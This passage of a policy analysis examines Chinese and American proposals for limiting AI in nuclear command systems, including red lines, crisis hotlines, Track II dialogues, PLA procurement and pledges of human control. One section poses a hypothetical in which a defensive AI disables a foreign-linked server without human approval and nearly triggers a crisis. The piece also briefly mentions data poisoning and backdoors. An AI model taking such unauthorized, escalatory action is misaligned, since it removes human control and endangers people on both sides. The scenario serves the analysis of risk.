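None of these participants proposes keeping AI out of nuclear command systems (NC3) altogether. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun calls a complete ban "unrealistic" and says the two countries should also consider AI's possible benefits. He proposes that they look for specific risks at each step in deploying nuclear weapons and deciding on their use. They could then agree on what to rule out.

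In September 2026, Sisson and Jiang made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Baptista and Chen reported on. The table compares these proposals with Kahl's 2025 suggestion, Jiang's earlier brief on emerging technologies, and the principle Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024.

| Proposal | What it would rule out | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
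| Biden and Xi | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | AI that gives warnings or advice |
| Kahl | Using AI to interfere with the other country's NC3 | Interfering with it by other means |
| Jiang's brief | Attacking AI systems within the other country's NC3, including by poisoning their data | Attacking parts of NC3 that don't use AI |
| Jiang, September 2026 | AI deciding alone to use nuclear weapons, or attacking NC3 autonomously | Attacks on NC3 that a person orders |
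| Sisson, September 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3 or strategically important infrastructure without a human decision to start them | The same attacks if a person decides to start them |

Sisson's rule would prevent a machine from starting a nuclear crisis by itself, but an American commander could still order an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear communications. Jiang's brief would rule out some of those attacks. This difference is important to Beijing because Chinese strategists already fear American plans to disable missiles before launch. Jiang's September red line is closer to Sisson's because it concerns autonomous attacks, though he also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems.

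In the brief, Jiang also suggests banning unmanned platforms from carrying nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first agree not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and later seek a worldwide treaty. Inspectors might find the ban easier to check than a rule about software.

The Chinese authors disagree about how soon governments should discuss such questions. In the 2026 collection, Sun advises the two countries to deepen principles they have already accepted "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". He would ask Britain, France and Russia to endorse human control over nuclear weapons, and consider extending the principle to other strategic systems. Qi, in the same collection, wants governments to make military AI a core subject of their security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons and strategic stability.

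Sun's approach is easier to carry out, since secrecy and a lack of trust make nuclear systems particularly hard to discuss. But to deepen a principle, the two governments eventually have to say which systems it covers, and the talks then become substantive, whatever the governments call them. Qi's approach would give military AI the attention its risks deserve, but it could make progress depend on some of the most difficult talks between the two countries. Jiang wants AI to be part of strategic stability talks, and so has to ask the governments to resume those talks first.

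### An automated defense mistaken for an attack

Baptista and Chen describe a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. Suppose, for example, that hackers enter an American military network through a server in China. An AI system defending the network disables the server within seconds, without human approval. The server also carries data from a Chinese early-warning radar. Chinese officers see the radar's connection fail and find signs of an American cyber operation. If they or their automated defenses retaliate, the two countries may be in a serious crisis before anyone has worked out what happened.

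Jiang proposes a military hotline for such incidents. Washington could use it to tell Beijing that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. In this case, Washington could immediately say that nobody had ordered an attack on the radar and that it was investigating.

Qi wants a channel with a narrower purpose. The two sides would not try to settle the crisis or decide who was to blame. They would only try to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, whether someone had faked it, and whether it was spreading. He lists the kinds of information that a short message could contain. In this example, the American message might read:

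- **Time window:** activity began at 02:10 and stopped at 02:14.
- **Affected sector:** military communications.
- **Confidence in attribution:** low; the original intruder is unknown.
- **Signs of spoofing:** the intruder used stolen credentials.
- **Containment:** automated action against outside servers is now off.

Beijing could not simply believe this, because an attacker might send the same message to delay retaliation. The last item is the most useful, since Chinese officers could see whether the activity stopped. Both sides would also need to know that the message was genuine. Kahl has proposed that they agree on ways to verify text and voice messages, so that neither side mistakes an AI-generated fake for an official message.

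Carla Freeman, who directs the Foreign Policy Institute at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, doubts, however, that Chinese officials would answer a hotline. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes a long record of Chinese officials refusing calls or responding late. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's call for several days. After two military aircraft collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In February 2023 the Chinese defense minister refused a call about the balloon that the United States had just shot down, although American officials thought the two countries had set up the line for such events.

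Freeman and McFarland give several reasons. Chinese officials can't speak until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days, and junior officers who talk to foreigners on their own risk accusations of foreign influence. Chinese leaders also believe that safety mechanisms encourage American forces to take more risks near China, just as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Fortune (2023) similarly reported that Chinese leaders see hotlines as an American way to avoid the consequences of a provocation. Some Chinese strategists treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, so they may not want to calm it quickly.

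Qi's design partly addresses the problem of hierarchy because leaders could approve the form of the message in advance and let duty officers fill in the facts without apologizing or accepting blame. But Qi doesn't say who would have this authority, and the system would fail if top leaders still had to approve every message. Freeman and McFarland discuss a useful addition proposed by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, a text-based line on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally replying. In the radar example, Washington would at least learn that Beijing had received its explanation.

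Shortening the message does much less to address the political objections. If Beijing thinks that a hotline makes American operations safer for Washington, or wants to keep up the pressure, it has little reason to use even a well-designed one. Some evidence suggests that it would make an exception for the worst cases. In the fall of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the presidential election, they took a call from General Mark Milley, who reassured them. An AI incident that threatened nuclear forces would be more like that case than the balloon incident. But in 2020 Beijing mainly had to listen. If a Chinese system caused the incident, Beijing would have to volunteer information about its own failure, and Milley's call doesn't show that it would.

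*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an AI incident line just before the summit in September 2026. Even if both sides answered it, such a line could not stop software that acts within seconds. It could only give leaders a reason to wait before they retaliate. Dong makes a similar case for consulting about AI-generated disinformation in a crisis, arguing that the Cold War hotline settled no major dispute but sometimes gave leaders a few more hours.

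### What Chinese and European experts agreed

CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization in Geneva, held the first four rounds of their dialogue with European experts in 2024 and 2025. The recommendations in the organizers' summary, Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are broader and more cautious than Sisson and Jiang's. Participants consistently agreed that the risks were urgent and that they should keep talking. They also drew up a common list of dangers, including poisoned data, overreliance on machines, and AI that makes it easier to resort to force.

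The participants worked through two scenarios. In one, an AI system that advises naval commanders misidentifies a civilian ship, and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate about it. In the other, an AI weapon causes unintended harm on land, and they considered how much responsibility lay with the system, its operators, or those overseeing their decisions. The participants recommended starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and exchanging information about serious incidents. Unlike Sisson and Jiang, they proposed no specific red lines for nuclear command.

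They did agree that militaries should slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave room for human judgment. In the case of the disabled server, this could have helped more than a hotline. If the American system had had to wait for a person before acting outside its own network, someone might have noticed the connection to the radar. But a delay would also give a real attacker more time, so neither military is likely to accept one unless it expects the other to do the same.

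## How much these views reveal about Chinese military intentions

### Two ways to read the scholars

On a favorable reading, the CISS scholars voice fears that Chinese strategists share, and their work can affect policy. They meet China's disarmament diplomats, hold seminars with researchers from PLA academies, and send summaries of the Brookings dialogue to government departments. Scholars can describe the state's fears accurately without being independent of it, and those close to officials may know better what worries them. The fears are also plausible. If China has the weaker nuclear force, its leaders have good reason to worry about AI that finds missiles or speeds up a crisis.

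On a skeptical reading, the scholars present a reassuring case to foreigners. CISS says it serves Chinese foreign policy, and it accepts commissioned research. Its scholars have no authority over the PLA's programs and publish almost nothing about them in English. China gives up little by warning about military AI, and the warnings may encourage American restraint. Ding and Jiang, writing in Chinese, urged China to get better at fighting with AI. The scholars could be sincere and still give foreigners no idea what the PLA will do.

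Experts outside the dialogue disagree about what talks with China can achieve, though none of those cited here was judging CISS itself. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), an article for the national security site Lawfare, Bresnick calls unofficial meetings of military AI and nuclear experts "useful forums for raising concerns". Wang and colleagues also suggest unofficial talks, on dangers that PLA publications neglect. Others expect less from talks or put more weight on official ones. According to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily's report on a Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis rejected arms control as a framework for now. Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed official dialogue, saying Chinese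 participants need a "green light from the top". If Chan is right, ideas prepared in unofficial talks would still need that approval.

### What Chinese officers and defense engineers write

Chinese experts have less reason to reassure foreigners when they write for one another in Chinese. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare for the Lawfare article. Most of the authors worked for the PLA or the defense industry. In almost every article that discussed escalation, the writers expected AI to make it harder to control. Their reasons resemble those of Fu and Qi: operations become faster, machines take over decisions, and systems behave in ways their users don't expect. Some authors feared that countries in a race would deploy systems before testing them properly.

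These warnings conflict with established Chinese thinking about crises, most of which predates military AI. According to Bresnick, that thinking holds that China can control an escalating conflict and even benefit from it. Officers who question this in a Chinese journal have little to gain from foreign opinion, so their warnings are more credible than they would be at an international conference. But Bresnick cautioned that the articles are not authoritative PLA guidance, and saw no sign that Beijing would soon change how it manages crises.

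An earlier review shows that some of this caution has little to do with arms control. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviewed 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, defense-industry authors 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Many of the authors worried that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly forces, and also that it would perform badly in combat. An officer worried about combat performance will want more testing, but that worry is no reason to accept limits on AI that works.

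Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence these authors have. Even those in the PLA may not know about its newest systems or may not be allowed to discuss them, and criticizing the PLA can damage a career. The two reviews may cover some of the same articles, so they can't be treated as fully independent evidence.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little concern about escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or AI that acts outside human control in PLA-related publications from January 2024 to July 2025. The writers mostly worried about AI failing in battle. They discussed scarce data, hidden backdoors, enemy deception, and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software selects.

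Wang and colleagues offer three possible explanations. PLA researchers may lack interest in these dangers or fail to appreciate them. They may discuss the dangers only in classified or internal journals. Or the PLA may leave the subject to civilians who specialize in safety. The third explanation would make scholars like those at CISS more important, because the Chinese system would depend on them to think about escalation, but it would also mean that the people who design the weapons leave that thinking to others.

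Wang and colleagues' results differ from Bresnick's partly because of the journals they searched. These included *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and an engineer writing about assigning targets to drones wouldn't normally discuss nuclear war. For some articles, they could read only an abstract or summary. However, they also searched state television and *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, so the use of technical journals can't explain all of the silence.

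Chris Buckley of the New York Times read more than 100 recent Chinese studies for an article published in November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he found Chinese military researchers fear American AI could help find, track and destroy China's missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decisions from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Sun of CISS told the newspaper that such risks are a serious concern in Beijing. The military researchers' similar concern is good evidence that the CISS scholars didn't make up the danger to Chinese missiles for foreign readers.

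### Fear of accidents and fear of American advantage

A government that fears accidents has a reason to limit its own military AI as well as its rival's. If it fears falling behind the United States, it has a reason to build more AI and more missiles, and to ask only the Americans for restraint. Chinese authors often express both fears, sometimes in the same article, so it is hard to tell from their use of the word "risk" which policy they would support.

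Both appear in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, for which CSET examined 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics. These writers most often argued that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and could weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They worried particularly about American systems, including the AGM-158C anti-ship missile and software that finds weaknesses in computer networks. CSET found that they tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their fears to the American belief during the Cold War in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

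An exaggerated fear can be sincere and still lead to a buildup. The authors often cited the American lead as a reason for China to invest more, and they also saw an opportunity. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* describes Chinese analysts who regard AI as a historic chance to "overtake on a curve", that is, to pass a leading rival while the technology is changing.

Some Chinese proposals would expose the United States to the same danger that Chinese authors fear for China. Alex Lewis Richter surveyed Chinese writing on AI and nuclear forces for the Jamestown Foundation in 2025. Some of the analysts feared that drone swarms could destroy Chinese missiles before China could retaliate. Others replied that drones with conventional explosives can't break hardened silos and would struggle to search mountain caves and oceans. But analysts also suggested that China could build large numbers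 of cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow waters that missile submarines must pass through and then follow the submarines. If this worked, American second-strike forces would become less secure.

Chinese experts also see AI as a way to make nuclear decisions safer. Jamestown reports hopes that it could separate real warnings from false ones and give leaders more time. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a 2018 CISS report in Chinese which argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders reliable information about rivals they don't trust, and that stronger silos could protect a country's ability to retaliate. The same reconnaissance could help a rival find missiles, the danger Qi now emphasizes.

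China's nuclear buildup suggests that the country is responding to the fear of a first strike by strengthening its own forces. Stanciuc reports about 620 warheads, some 320 missile silos in China's northern deserts, and a long-range missile test from a submarine in July 2026. China is also testing AI to help its missiles evade defenses. The buildup has other causes too, so it doesn't show how much China is responding to American AI.

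### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement requests are a better guide to military plans than articles, because the PLA publishes them to spend money. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, read a large subset themselves, and checked the original Chinese. The study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

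The PLA wanted AI to support decisions at many levels. It requested software to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data, as well as help choosing targets. One system was to control more than 80 airborne vehicles at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also sought ways to detect American ships and submarines, to counter American systems in space, and to make and detect deepfakes. The three researchers also wrote about the PLA's requests in *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the essay covers requests from the past three years and adds tests of AI for unmanned combat vehicles.

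Tools like these worry the civilian scholars. The PLA is asking for AI that speeds up decisions, despite Qi's concern about events moving too fast for commanders. It also wants software that collects large amounts of public data to inform strategic decisions. Jiang's concern about poisoned data applies here, because an adversary could plant false stories in those sources. Professed caution hasn't stopped the PLA from seeking such systems. The American and Israeli militaries use similar ones, so the requests don't show that China is unusually reckless.

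Probasco and colleagues think many of the projects are experiments, because most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. They found no requests for major weapons, but their data excludes classified requests. A request also doesn't show whether the PLA deployed the product or who would have to approve a strike. No set of requests would include projects that cautious officers decided not to start. The PLA may therefore be limiting how it uses AI in ways that foreigners can't see.

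Saalman's evidence on systems connected to nuclear forces comes largely from technical, media and industry reports. These suggest that China uses AI in radars, early-warning aircraft and the guidance of the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. China could use AI in these ways and still keep a promise to let only people decide on nuclear use, but the AI could shape the information those people rely on.

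### Promises of human control

*PLA Daily* regularly says that AI cannot replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for phrases that give a person the final decision or the responsibility for it. The number of articles making this claim about AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of that coverage making the claim rose from about 5 percent to about 6 percent.

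The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission and prints nothing without authorization. Lim therefore treats the articles as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, not of what officers believe. The commitment matters because the main audience is the PLA itself. However, it covers who should make the final decision and places few limits on what the PLA may build. AI may sort data, draft options and discard some of them before a commander sees any. The newspaper also accepts systems that act on their own within limits while a person supervises. Most of the tools that Probasco and colleagues describe could meet this commitment.

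Human control also depends on whether commanders can overrule a machine. In January 2026, China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Lim argues that the purges show Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that Xi hopes AI will make up for their weaknesses. Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for a weak officer corps. If the PLA gives an officer software because it doubts his judgment, he may find it hard to reject the software's advice, and human control could weaken without any change in the official position.

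China has been unwilling to turn its general promises into shared commitments. At a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, and China was not among them. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegation called for prudence and human control of weapons, and said China would advance intelligentization but not join an arms race. Saalman notes that China also did not endorse the Blueprint for Action at the previous summit, in 2024.

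The United States also declined to sign in A Coruña, so the refusal doesn't show that China is the less cautious of the two. Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, gave several reasons for China's decision, including vague wording and the fear that the declaration would preserve Western dominance. He also wrote that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy military AI. Jin doesn't speak for the government, but this last reason fits the procurement requests. It suggests that Beijing accepts the principle of human control as long as it doesn't slow the PLA down.

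### Whether the scholars have influenced policy

Any influence the scholars have most likely comes through Chinese diplomats. Baptista and Chen report that the foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles nuclear weapons, is also formally responsible for AI. A deputy head of that department led the delegation in A Coruña. Diplomats write China's positions for international meetings, but they don't decide what the PLA buys. They may also influence the scholars. Ambassador Shen briefed the CISS delegation before the Geneva consultations, so a scholar who sounds like an official may be repeating the official position.

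Baptista and Chen write that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, but that neither government has publicly endorsed its proposals. Agreements that came after the dialogue could have had other causes, and several had other supporters.

One example is the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 (Qi's essay misdates it to December) that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, as Saalman notes. It therefore didn't need the dialogue to adopt the principle. It is less clear why Beijing agreed. The dialogue may have made the idea more familiar to Chinese officials, but others had recommended it too, including Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who recall in War on the Rocks that they had argued for the same step in an earlier article.

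China's later wording was less specific. A November 2025 white paper on arms control called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" without explicitly mentioning nuclear ones. China had used this phrase at the United Nations in 2021. Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may shift. The broader phrase could include nuclear weapons, so Beijing hasn't necessarily withdrawn its promise.

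In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to open government talks. Sisson and Jiang published their proposals in early September, including Jiang's hotline for AI incidents. Later that month, after the two leaders met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for such incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The order of events alone does not show that the two scholars influenced the outcome.

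There are other possible explanations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. In the same week, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for rapid incident reporting. These speeches can't have been the original cause either, because Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before. Company leaders and participants in the dialogue may all have raised the idea privately much earlier, and the idea resembles the Cold War hotline, which everyone involved already knew about.

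The details of the channel may eventually provide better evidence. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House follows Trump in calling AI "super intelligence", and neither defines an incident. If the governments later adopted a definition from the two glossaries, or a message format like Qi's, the dialogue's influence would be much easier to see.

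The most recent agreement goes beyond nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Sun had wanted the two countries to consider extending the nuclear principle to other strategic systems, and this agreement moves in that direction. But Chinese diplomats had called for human control over weapons for years, so Xi could agree without changing China's position.

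Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's wording is also weaker than either team's definition of meaningful human control. An officer who activates a weapon he doesn't understand and leaves it to choose its own targets is involved in the decision, but he would not have meaningful control under either definition.
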